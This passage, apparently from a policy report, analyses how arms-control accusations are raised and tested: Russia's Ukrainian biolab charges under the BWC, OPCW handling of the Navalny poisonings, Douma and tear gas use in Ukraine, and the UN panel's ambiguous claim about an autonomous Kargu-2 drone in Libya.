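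The effects on other business were more serious. When NATO's representative began to criticise Russia's "profoundly irresponsible campaign of disinformation", the Russian delegation interrupted and argued that international organisations had no formal right to speak. The president tried to settle the question privately and failed, and the organisations still waiting to speak lost their turn. Panama had proposed that members consider equal participation by men and women in work on the treaty. France, Senegal and Togo had proposed a website for sharing good practice in laboratory safety and security. The Russian delegate responded to both proposals by saying that members should first deal with the serious problems over Articles I and IV, meaning Russia's accusations. The proposals ended up in an annex, with no decision to carry them out.

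Whether the accusation caused these losses is less clear. Sundelson and colleagues acknowledge that Russia might have interrupted NATO anyway because of the war. Russia had also stated its position on gender before it raised Ukraine, and it argued that laboratory safety was not part of the treaty's core business. It might well have blocked both proposals on those grounds alone. The link is much stronger for the final declaration, because the disputed sentence was about the accusation itself.

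### The arguments Russia repeated

For the second half of the study, two researchers separately coded transcripts of the Russian statements, then met to settle their differences. They identified five recurring ways of presenting the accusation:

- Russia follows the rules, and its opponents are destructive.
- Only Western countries reject the charges, and they pass off their own view as the world's.
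- The dispute proves that the treaty needs verification.
- The details of the Ukrainian projects are incriminating.
- The matter remains unresolved.

The study did not test whether any of this persuaded other delegates. The argument about verification probably had the widest appeal, since many members want a binding protocol and the United States did reject one in 2001. The Russian delegation claimed that Washington was still blocking a protocol so that it could continue illegal work abroad, although the United States had by then expressed interest in new negotiations. Russia also dismissed voluntary visits, such as the one to Georgia's Lugar Center, as "programmed in advance by Western countries", although they were the one form of outside checking that an accused country had offered.

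Russia mostly repeated the details it had given in September, citing the 422 units of cholera in Odesa, the migrating birds, the mosquito patent and the Turkish drones. Turkey's delegation again had to explain that the aircraft carried no such equipment. Britain and the United States had publicly answered these points in September, but on 1 December the Russian delegate told the conference, "Until the questions we put forward are resolved, they will remain open".

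### From the working group to the end of 2026

The new working group gave Russia a regular place to raise the matter. In August 2023, Russia submitted a new paper of questions and maintained that the old ones were still pending. That December, it refused to adopt the rules of procedure for the annual meeting of members in Geneva unless they barred international and non-governmental organisations from speaking, citing NATO's speech of the previous year. Other members would not accept the condition, the chair could not find a compromise, and the meeting stalled. Independent experts with no connection to NATO risked losing their chance to address the delegates.

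Konstantin Vorontsov, who had led the Russian delegation in September 2022, summed up Russia's position for the First Committee three years later. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025), he said the questions about Ukraine "remain unanswered". He added a new argument, that information from the American administration about the aid agency USAID had confirmed Russia's claims, but he did not identify the information.

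Vorontsov also listed what Russia wanted from the working group: mobile biomedical units, a scientific advisory committee, declarations of military biological work abroad, and a mechanism to investigate alleged violations. The last two would address real gaps. Fuller declarations would have given other governments an official American account of the Ukrainian projects in one place, and with an investigation mechanism the Security Council would not have had to improvise. But Vorontsov also insisted that only consensus decisions could make the treaty reliable. If consensus were required to launch an investigation as well as to create the mechanism, any accused member could block an investigation.

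The group held its eighth session in February 2026 and its ninth in August. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported progress on a body to review scientific developments. It named transfer controls as an especially contested subject, because some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers. This disagreement would exist without Russia's accusation, so the accusation does not explain all of the negotiation's slow pace.

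After August the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for the 2027 review conference. On 7 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group in a video message that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If another member lodged an Article VI complaint now, the Council would have no more guidance on how to investigate it than it had in 2022.

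### Tulsi Gabbard's four slides

Russia received unexpected support in 2026 from Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, who had announced in May that she was resigning. On 12 June her office, ODNI, published *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), a press release about American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Gabbard claimed that "powerful people" had intentionally covered up the laboratories and that some had carried out dangerous gain-of-function research.

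The evidence consisted of four partly redacted slides, all about Ukraine. One, published by ODNI (2026), refers to "over 40 labs built and supported" and lists germs including anthrax, plague, Ebola, Marburg and Lassa. Another gives the cost of four laboratories. The most expensive, at about $3.5 million, was at the anti-plague institute in Odesa whose collection had featured in Russia's case. A third describes American payments to a Ukrainian scientist for studying the genomes of bird flu and other highly infectious viruses.

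The remaining slide reproduces part of an intelligence assessment of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv. Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* reports that the institute held hundreds of samples of dangerous germs, including the bacteria that cause brucellosis. The analysts warned that Russian forces might damage or capture the institute, and that Russia might use it in propaganda. DisinfoWatch, a project that tracks disinformation, pointed out that the other slides promoted the story the analysts had warned about.

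The press release and the slides support some of the claims made about them much better than others.

| Claim | Support in the release and slides |
|---|---|
| The United States funded laboratories in Ukraine | Strong: names, contractors and costs |
| Ukrainian laboratories held dangerous germs | Strong: a list of germs, some dating from Soviet times |
| It funded some 80 more laboratories in other countries | A total in the press release, but no slide about them |
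| Some laboratories did gain-of-function research | An assertion, with no laboratory or experiment named |
| Officials hid the programme from the public | An assertion, which earlier public documents contradict |
| Ukraine had a biological weapons programme | None, and Gabbard did not allege one |

The slides do use the abbreviation "BW", for biological weapons, but in connection with germs left over from the Soviet period and with America's own biodefence industry. The Belarusian Investigative Center's *Antifake / Factcheck 26 June* (2026) notes that the Kharkiv institute may have taken part in the Soviet weapons programme. That would have been a reason to secure its collection. Studying a virus's genome is also not the same as making the virus more dangerous. Gabbard wrote in March 2022 that she was "not convinced" there were biological weapons or weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and that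 she was worried about ordinary laboratories in a war zone.

The claim of a cover-up is hard to reconcile with what the American government had published. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) cites a Pentagon fact sheet from March 2022 that gave the number of Ukrainian sites and put American spending at about $200 million since 2005. It also traces Gabbard's table of projects to a contractor's public report from 2019. The State Department had described the programme in April 2020 on a web page that disappeared under the administration in which Gabbard served.

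Gabbard's supporters countered, according to Fox News, that critics had unfairly dismissed legitimate questions about oversight as Russian propaganda. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the American debate in 2022. A person could ask whether a Ukrainian laboratory with anthrax in its freezers was secure without believing that it made weapons. But the slides contain little that helps answer that question.

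### Reactions to the release

Biodefence specialists harshly criticised the quality of the material. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the release a "nothing burger". The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, found that none of the material came from a finished intelligence product and that one slide was a draft memo with unresolved comments in its margins. The release's map put Kyiv where Odesa is and included a nonexistent city called "Cherniv".

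The conservative activist Laura Loomer claimed that several of the graphics closely resembled material from Russian intelligence services, and the Pandora Report says the last two slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. If so, Russia has been citing its own briefing as American confirmation. But the resemblance alone does not prove copying, because Gabbard's staff and the Russian services could have used the same source documents. Some of the content came from Black & Veatch, the American contractor that built the laboratories, and Russia had already circulated similar company documents at the UN.

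The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, welcomed the release as confirmation of warnings she and the defence ministry had given for years, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026). A pro-Russian bot network posted at least six fake videos about the release in one day, according to a group that monitors the network.

Ihar Tur, a host on Belarusian state television, announced on 15 June that "the propaganda was right" because he and his colleagues had always said the laboratories existed. In March 2022 he had gone further, telling viewers that the laboratories were developing biological weapons. The Belarusian Investigative Center compared the two broadcasts. Because "biolab" can mean either a veterinary clinic's test room or a weapons plant, a speaker can offer evidence of the first and let the audience assume the second.

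Ukraine's foreign ministry replied that the country "has never developed, produced, or stockpiled biological weapons" and that its work with the United States concerned public health. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine denies biolab claims as Habbard map mislocates Kyiv* reports that the ministry also recalled that Ukraine had declared the matter fully closed at the members' meeting of December 2023. Ukraine had good grounds for its denial, but neither it nor Russia had the authority to decide alone whether the matter was closed. Only the members together could decide that, and they had never agreed on a finding.

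### Russia's demands of October 2026

In 2025, Vorontsov said that components of biological weapons "were being developed" in Ukraine. On 20 October 2026, he told the First Committee that such work had gone on "or is still going on", according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. He also cited Gabbard's acknowledgement that Washington had funded "potentially risky" experiments with viruses, and argued that it merely confirmed Russia's claims.

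Gabbard had written about funding, dangerous germs and poor oversight, while Russia's claim was about weapons. The change of tense extended the accusation to the present, but Vorontsov's only new support was Gabbard's release, which does not allege a weapons programme, past or present.

Vorontsov demanded that the United States, as one of the treaty's depositaries, give proper answers. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov had complained earlier that neither Washington nor Kyiv had replied officially about the laboratories, according to RT's *МИД* (2026). But both governments had answered at length in Geneva in September 2022. Ryabkov's complaint may be fair if he meant questions prompted by the Gabbard release, but it would not justify describing the original questions as unanswered.

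On the same day, Russia and 17 other states called on Guterres to review the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which investigates alleged use of biological or chemical weapons but not their possession. The signatories include China, Iran, Kazakhstan and Algeria, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). They argue that the mechanism's main procedures have not changed since the General Assembly endorsed them in 1990.

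The First Committee rejected a Russian resolution on the mechanism in 2020, 2021 and 2022, the last time by 65 votes to 30, with 77 abstentions. In 2023 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote to Guterres directly, and Russia began collecting signatures for a joint statement. Unlike a resolution, neither a letter nor a joint statement can be voted down. Russia's delegate spoke for a group of 14 states that October. There were 17 signatories by 2025, and Algeria became the 18th in 2026.

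The request, as written, is not unreasonable. The 2025 version, the *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025), cites a clause in the mechanism's guidelines that says the Secretary-General should review them periodically with the help of expert consultants, and acknowledges that a 2007 update revised a few points in the technical appendices. Science has changed considerably since then, and scientists who are not aligned with Russia also want a stronger mechanism. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* predicts that allegations will become more frequent and argues that every UN member would benefit from a body able to confirm or refute them independently.

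When the committee debated Russia's resolution in 2022, the United States, the European Union and New Zealand replied that the Secretary-General could already update the procedures when necessary. They also feared that the resolution would damage the mechanism's independence. The mechanism is the only UN procedure for investigating germ weapons that no permanent member can veto, and governments that reopen its rules might add a consent requirement. The joint statement does not ask for such a change, so this remains a suspicion about what Russia would seek once a review began.

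### What Russia gained and lost

Russia's surest gain from the accusation was attention. The treaty has no penalty for an unfounded complaint, and between March 2022 and October 2026 Russia raised the accusation in the Security Council, a formal consultative meeting, a review conference, the working group and the First Committee. Each time, other governments had to prepare replies or leave the claim unanswered.

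Russia also continued to use the accusation to justify the war. In 2025 Vorontsov was still describing the alleged work near Russia's borders as "a direct threat to our national security", much as Putin had in March 2022. It is unknown how many people this persuaded, inside Russia or elsewhere. The Gabbard release suggests that a state that repeats a claim for long enough may eventually get a useful endorsement, but Russia could hardly have planned on that one.

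Russia's leverage over conference texts was mostly the power to block them. It could stop members from agreeing on a declaration that left out its concerns, but it could not make them adopt one that included them. Any other member could have done the same under the consensus rule, and the accusation gave Russia a reason to do so.

Russia won hardly any support for the charge itself. After the consultations of September 2022, only China backed it in the Council and at the review conference. Eighteen states signed the 2026 text, but 17 of them had also signed the 2025 version, which does not mention Ukraine, so the signatures are not a sign of growing belief in the charge. Cuba, Syria and Zimbabwe, which had backed Russia's closing statement in 2022, signed neither version. Still, Russia does not seem to have lost many supporters by making the accusation. The vote on its resolution in 2022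 was very similar to the votes of 2020 and 2021, before the complaint.

Russia's motives can only be inferred, but its conduct is consistent with wanting a lasting grievance more than an answer. It repeated charges without engaging with the replies, and it treated the lack of consensus as proof that its concerns were valid. A government that sincerely believed in a hidden weapons programme might also have kept raising the subject. But it would have had a strong interest in an inquiry that others would trust, and Russia had passed up the chance to negotiate one in October 2022.

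The campaign probably also harmed Russia's own proposals. At the review conference, Russia asked for a form for members to declare biological work abroad, and for rules on investigating complaints. Both were worth discussing, and three years later Vorontsov was still asking for them. Sundelson and colleagues explain that governments risked appearing to concede the accusation if they accepted these ideas, but risked Russia blocking something else if they refused.

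## Chemical weapons accusations under a treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, unlike the BWC. Its 193 members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which works with a network of approved laboratories and has an elected Executive Council of 41 governments. Russia, Ukraine, Syria and the United States all belong. So far, inspections have only partly changed how accusations between these governments end, which suggests that the inability to check Russia's claims was not the only problem in 2022. In disputes over a poisoned Russian politician, a Syrian town and the war in Ukraine, the OPCW established facts that a BWC meeting could not have, but the accused governments continued to deny the charges.

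### From a written question to an inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the rules for accusations, and some draft AI agreements take it as a model. A member that doubts another's compliance can question that member directly. The questioned member must reply within 10 days with "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and explain how the information resolves the matter. If the questioner is not satisfied, it can take several further steps.

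| Step | Who starts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions to another member | Any member | Reply within 10 days |
| Questions sent through the Executive Council | Any member | Council forwards them within 24 hours; reply within 10 days |
| Group of experts examines the available information | The Council, if the questioner wants more | None |
| Special session of the Council | The questioner | None |
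| Special session of all members | The questioner | After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if urgent |
| Challenge inspection | Any member, at any stage | At least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives |

A challenge inspection can cover any place on another member's territory or under its control. The accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's director-general checks that the request is complete, chooses the team and notifies the accused state, which must let the inspectors in. The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access. It may also turn away an observer sent by the accuser, but the inspectors must then record the refusal in their report.

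Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping the inspection takes three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats, nine abstentions among the other members are enough for the inspection to proceed. The accuser doesn't have to win a vote, whereas in November 2022 Russia needed nine votes in the Security Council, and no veto, to start an inquiry.

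Because it is easy to start an inspection, the treaty includes a check on misuse. All members receive the inspectors' report, and the Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, the Council must examine whether the accuser should pay any of the cost. Paying would hardly deter a government that is already funding a war, but a formal finding of abuse might, because other governments could cite it whenever the accuser repeated the charge.

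### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* pointed out in 2026, so nobody knows how well such inspections work. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, told Meduza that an inspection in Russia over Navalny's poisoning would probably find little. Somebody could have made the poison in an ordinary laboratory and removed the traces before the inspectors came. The treaty's verification annex allows up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site, which is ample time to clean a laboratory bench, though not to hide a large factory.

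An inspection that found nothing would also help the accused state, which could cite the report for years. A careful accuser would therefore want to know exactly which building to name before it requested an inspection, and it might have to reveal how it knew.

The arms control researchers Meier and Kelle (2021) add that Russia could retaliate with requests of its own and might even threaten to leave the treaty. The fear of retaliation is reasonable, since a dishonest accuser can also proceed without votes. Governments have also had less confrontational options. A state that has samples or a surviving victim can ask the OPCW for technical assistance, which requires no access to the accused country. Each year without a challenge inspection probably makes the first request look more drastic.

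### The questions about Alexei Navalny

On 20 August 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk. Doctors in Omsk treated him for two days before a chartered plane took him to Berlin. A German military laboratory there identified a nerve agent of the Novichok group, first developed in the Soviet Union. Germany asked the OPCW for assistance. Five laboratories eventually found a substance similar in structure to chemicals that members had added to the treaty's control lists in 2019.

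On 5 October 2021 Britain, on behalf of 45 states, asked Russia four questions under Article IX: what it had done about the incident, what its investigations had found, what further steps it planned, and how its promised cooperation with the OPCW was going. Meier and Kelle call such a request the softest instrument the treaty offers. In the questions, the 45 states presented the matter as a possible failure to enforce the ban at home and did not accuse Russia of using a chemical weapon, so Russia could have answered without admitting to an attempted murder.

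Russia replied two days later with a 235-page file of correspondence, news articles and German parliamentary questions. It also sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the OPCW's staff. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, stressed that Russia had met the deadline and said he expected "exhaustive, sufficient answers", according to TASS's *Russia presents response on Navalny case to 45 countries' request*. Russia made a similar demand for "exhaustive explanations" in Geneva the following year.

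The four governments also replied on time. France refused to share its laboratory results and told Russia to open a transparent inquiry of its own, while Sweden referred questions about the chemical's formula to Germany (Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning*, 2021). Germany pointed to the OPCW's report, but Russia complained in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021) that the report omitted the formula because Germany had insisted on removing it. Russia called the replies "bereft of substance" and still wanted to know who had accompanied Navalny on the plane, and what part his colleague Maria Pevchikh had played in bringing a water bottle with traces of the poison to Berlin.

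Russia had a fair point about the formula. A police force investigating a poisoning would want the laboratory data, and the four governments kept referring Russia to one another. The good reasons for not publishing a nerve agent's recipe hardly apply to Russia, whose scientists developed the Novichok group.

But the 45 states had asked about Russia's own conduct, and Russia did not need the formula to answer them. Its complaint even partly answers them by mentioning a preliminary police inquiry that had not yet led to a criminal case. The United Kingdom (2021) noted that Russian doctors had been able to take their own samples, and objected that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions". The United Kingdom also accused Russia of blocking a visit by OPCW experts that Russia had requested. Russia blamed the OPCW, which had rejected Russia's proposal to jointly examine the remaining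 samples at a laboratory in St Petersburg.

Every government replied within the ten-day limit. But nobody had the authority to decide whether a reply was sufficient, so the exchange ended much as the Geneva consultations did a year later. The difference was that other governments had the OPCW's laboratory findings and did not have to rely on Germany's word that somebody had poisoned Navalny.

### A second poisoning and a second request

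Navalny died in an Arctic prison colony on 16 February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from him. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes poisoning as "highly likely the cause of death". FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argued for a formal OPCW investigation, since nobody had started one.

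On 5 March 2026 the five governments sent their questions through the Executive Council, which the 45 had not done in October 2021. Russia replied, and the Council's chairperson sent its answer to the members on 13 March (OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). France raised the matter again in a note of 4 May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

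Russia dismissed the charge as "absurd insinuations" and argued that the treaty does not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government thanked the director-general for confirming that the treaty does cover it. The treaty's text supports him, because it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even if it is not on a control list.

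Germany (2026) went further and told the Council that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme. That is a lot to infer from one death. If Blum is right that an ordinary laboratory could have made the poison, its use suggests a small operation at least as much as a programme.

The public evidence was also weaker than in 2020. The five accusing governments relied on their own laboratories, whereas in 2020 the OPCW itself collected samples from Navalny and had them tested. The five governments could still be right, but an undecided government has less evidence to judge by. The European Union (2026) told the Council that it was still awaiting a credible answer about the 2020 poisoning. In June it imposed sanctions on 15 people and one organisation, mostly over that earlier attack, according to the Pandora Report.

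### Douma and the inspectors who disagreed

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that the Syrian army was about to retake. Rescue workers blamed chlorine dropped from a helicopter. A week later, before any inspector had reached the town, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites. Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack, and Russia brought residents of Douma to The Hague to testify that there had been no gas.

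The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but it had no mandate to say who used it. Its inspectors first entered the affected buildings two weeks after the attack, by which time residents had buried the dead. They took samples, interviewed witnesses and had outside engineers study two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed. In its final report, published in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. It found no nerve agent.

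Russia and Syria objected that the damage to the cylinders and the buildings did not fit a fall from a helicopter. From May 2019, leaked documents showed that some people inside the OPCW had doubts too. Ian Henderson, an inspector who had examined the cylinders, had written in an unpublished assessment that it was more likely somebody had placed them by hand. WikiLeaks then published a June 2018 email in which another inspector protested that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. Henderson repeated his view at an informal Security Council meeting that Russia arranged in January 2020.

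The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, answered the following month. He said that Henderson had assisted the mission but had never been a member of it. He also said that the other inspector had not left the command post in Damascus, and that the mission had done most of its work after that inspector left the organisation. According to Arias, the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson disputed this account of his role.

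In his reply, Arias explained why the two inspectors might have missed later evidence, but he did not show that Henderson's engineering was wrong. A detailed technical rebuttal would have done more to reassure people who had not made up their minds. The OPCW did not provide one until a different team reported in January 2023.

This was the Investigation and Identification Team, which can name those responsible. The treaty's members created it in June 2018, after Russia vetoed the renewal of an earlier joint inquiry in the Security Council. Russia and Syria opposed the new team, but they had no veto in The Hague and lost by 82 votes to 24. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom it had identified. It also examined the theory that the attack was staged and found no solid evidence for it.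 Syria refused to work with the team, and both Syria and Russia rejected the report.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and the leaks had exposed a real disagreement among specialists. Still, the 2023 report covered the physical evidence in far more detail than its critics had, and is the better guide to what happened. The same team has also found that Islamic State militants used chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*, so it has not blamed only the Syrian government.

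The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 changed Syria's position more than any report had. According to the Pandora Report, the new government announced in May 2026 that it had found chemical weapons that Assad's officials had hidden from inspectors. They included ingredients for the nerve agent sarin, more than 50 bombs of a type used in a 2017 attack and more than 20 rockets of a type used in 2013. The find shows that Assad's government had lied to the OPCW about its stocks, but because these were weapons for sarin, it does not settle who dropped chlorine on Douma. Routine inspections cover the sites a government declares. Inspectors could have visited an undeclared site through a challenge inspection, if another government had known where to send them.

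### What the OPCW found in Ukraine

Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons. In 2024 the OPCW described the early claims by both sides as "insufficiently substantiated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat. A formal OPCW investigation of alleged use requires a "specific substantiated request" from a member, as the Arms Control Association explains. Ukraine made a smaller request, asking the OPCW to test evidence that Ukraine had already collected.

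The OPCW has published three reports on these requests. All concern CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. OPCW (2024) examined an incident in September 2024, and OPCW (2025) examined three more from October 2024. The third, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (OPCW, 2025), concerns an attack on 28 February 2025 and shows how inspectors can build a record without seeing the scene.

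That morning, a border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone. His commander shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away, and it crashed and caught fire. Guards photographed the wreck and two grenades, and Ukrainian investigators collected samples the next day while several cameras recorded them. The OPCW's experts later interviewed six people, with no Ukrainian officials in the room other than the witness being interviewed. They checked the times on photographs and phone messages and confirmed the chain of custody for each sample. Two laboratories then tested the samples separately.

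The laboratories found CS or its breakdown products in both grenades and in the soil and plants beside them. Investigators had left behind an object that looked like part of a fuse, and one laboratory found a faint trace of CS in soil taken 15 metres away for comparison. Neither problem seriously weakens the finding that the grenades had contained tear gas.

The experts did not say who sent the drone. Their task was to evaluate Ukraine's evidence, and the OPCW had stressed in its first report that it did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical (The Moscow Times, 2024). Ukraine argues that Russian factories make this type of grenade. According to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*, a Russian battalion commander also claimed in May 2023 that his side had dropped grenades with chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers.

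TASS emphasised that only Ukrainians had collected the samples, which is true and is stated in the OPCW's report. Ukraine could in theory have planted captured Russian grenades, because custody records don't show what happened to evidence before it was collected. But it would also have had to fake the drone footage and phone messages, and coach the witnesses. Russian responsibility is by far the most likely explanation, although the OPCW has not confirmed it.

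The OPCW's findings also cover very little of what Ukraine alleges. Ukraine (2026) told the Executive Council in March that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents, but the three reports cover only five of them and seven grenades. A more serious American and British charge, that Russia has used the choking agent chloropicrin, does not depend on these reports. In 2025 Ukraine asked for a team like the one that had named culprits in Syria, but in March 2026 it was still describing the OPCW's work as support for its own investigation.

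### Russia's request for a visit

Russia accuses Ukraine of firing chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026, and of mining and blowing up tanks of ammonia and acids, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. In March 2025, TASS's *Russia bewildered at OPCW's lack of response* reported that Russia had cited tests by a defence ministry laboratory certified by the OPCW. Certification is a sign that the laboratory is competent, but it does not make the ministry's scientists independent in a dispute about the ministry's own war.

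Russia seems to have recognised the problem. In July 2025 it asked the OPCW for technical assistance under the clause Ukraine had used, and according to TASS it hoped a visit would "dispel any doubts". The Russian agency Sputnik reported that Russian officials were still discussing the visit with the OPCW on 25 November 2026, and the newspaper Izvestia expected it in 2027. By comparison, Ukraine received its third report less than four months after the incident.

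The reason for the delay is not public. Russian commentators blame Western obstruction, but Russia may have set terms that the OPCW could not accept, as seems to have happened in the Navalny case. If the OPCW caused the delay, it should explain why. It cannot expect states friendly to Russia to trust its work in Ukraine if it tests only one side's evidence.

Meanwhile, both sides have kept repeating their charges. At the members' annual conference in November 2026, Russia's deputy envoy complained that his country's accusers had no convincing evidence and were manipulating the facts, according to the news site Lenta.ru. The next day, RIA Novosti quoted the Russian envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, as accusing Ukraine's sponsors of doing everything they could to hide its crimes.

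### Decisions by majority

At the same conference, Russia failed for the fourth year in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, the Ukrainian agency UNN reported. No member has a permanent seat or a veto, so a majority can act against a powerful government, as it did when it created the Syria team. In April 2021, members also suspended Syria's voting rights, over Russian objections, after Syria failed to answer the OPCW about earlier attacks.

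Majority decisions also give the losing side a reason to reject the institution. According to Vesti, Tarabrin complained that countries with shared military and political interests now control more than a third of the Council. The concern is understandable, but a third of the seats does not give a bloc control of the Council. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the members, or 28 votes, so a bloc of 14 or 15 could block a decision but would need many other governments to pass one.

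Such a bloc could not stop a challenge inspection either. Tarabrin also alleges that Ukraine has a system for producing toxic chemicals, and these inspections are meant to resolve such suspicions. Russia could name a site and request an inspection at any time, and Ukraine's allies would need 31 votes to prevent it. The war would make the visit dangerous, and Russia may not know of a suitable site. But Russia can no longer argue, as it did in the Security Council, that Western votes block an inquiry.

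Russia has not given up on the OPCW. It still stands for election to the Council, and it would hardly have asked for a visit if it thought the organisation's findings were worthless. If inspectors visit in 2027 and find chloropicrin in Russian samples with a sound chain of custody, Ukraine and its allies will have to decide whether to accept evidence gathered under rules they have relied on themselves.

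## The claim that an autonomous drone attacked people in Libya

A UN panel reported in March 2021 that drones or autonomous weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya's civil war the year before. Some journalists and campaigners took the panel's words as evidence that a machine had attacked people, and perhaps killed them, without a human choosing the targets. Nobody has settled that claim, partly because software that selects a target leaves no trace at the scene comparable to the tear gas residue in soil and on grenades that allowed the OPCW to confirm the gas in Ukraine.

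The panel's members were independent experts who, unlike a government at war, had no obvious motive to invent a charge. But outsiders could not check their claim much better than they could check Russia's.

### A passage in an arms embargo report

The Security Council banned arms transfers to Libya in 2011 and set up a panel of experts to report on breaches. The panel's mandate also covered frozen assets, travel bans, oil smuggling and human rights violations, but not AI. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun et al., 2021) discusses autonomous weapons only in a short account of how illegal supplies had changed the war.

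At the end of 2019, forces led by Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, controlled the roads into Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. Turkey then sent the government warships, air defences, drones and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive, and Haftar's troops eventually retreated. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at a target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with their operator.

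The first of these sentences uses the word "or", so remotely piloted drones could have done all the hunting it describes. The second describes what the weapons could do without a data link. The panel did not write that operators had cut the link or that the software had picked the targets. It went somewhat further in the next paragraph, writing that retreating units faced "continual harassment" from both the armed drones and the autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, Kargu-2s or similar weapons did attack Haftar's forces. But the panel used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as the name of a type of weapon, and an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, so these attacks may not have been autonomous.

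The panel gave no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack and reported no deaths from one. The "significant casualties" it mentioned in this passage were losses of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, not of his soldiers. James Vincent of The Verge mistakenly applied the phrase to the troops in an otherwise careful article of June 2021. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* as part of a teaching case for the Red Cross.

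### The panel's evidence

The panel listed its sources for the whole account of the offensive in a single footnote, which cites confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two publications by research institutes, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The panel did not say which of these supported the sentence about programming. It had good reason to protect informants in a civil war, but a reader cannot tell whether an informant had watched an operator set up the drones or had only read the manufacturer's brochure.

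The panel was far more precise about other matters. It counted at least 505 Russian military cargo flights to Libya in 2020 and, as an example, listed each August flight with its date and flight number. The panel's mandate explains the difference. Turkey broke the embargo by supplying the Kargu-2, regardless of how the drone found its targets, so the panel had little reason to investigate the drone's software. It listed the transfer as a Turkish violation that it had identified on 27 May 2020.

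It would also have found this difficult, because the pandemic restricted its travel and Haftar's liaison officer did not answer its letters. Haftar's troops were the people most likely to have seen the attacks and kept the wreckage.

### Headlines and denials

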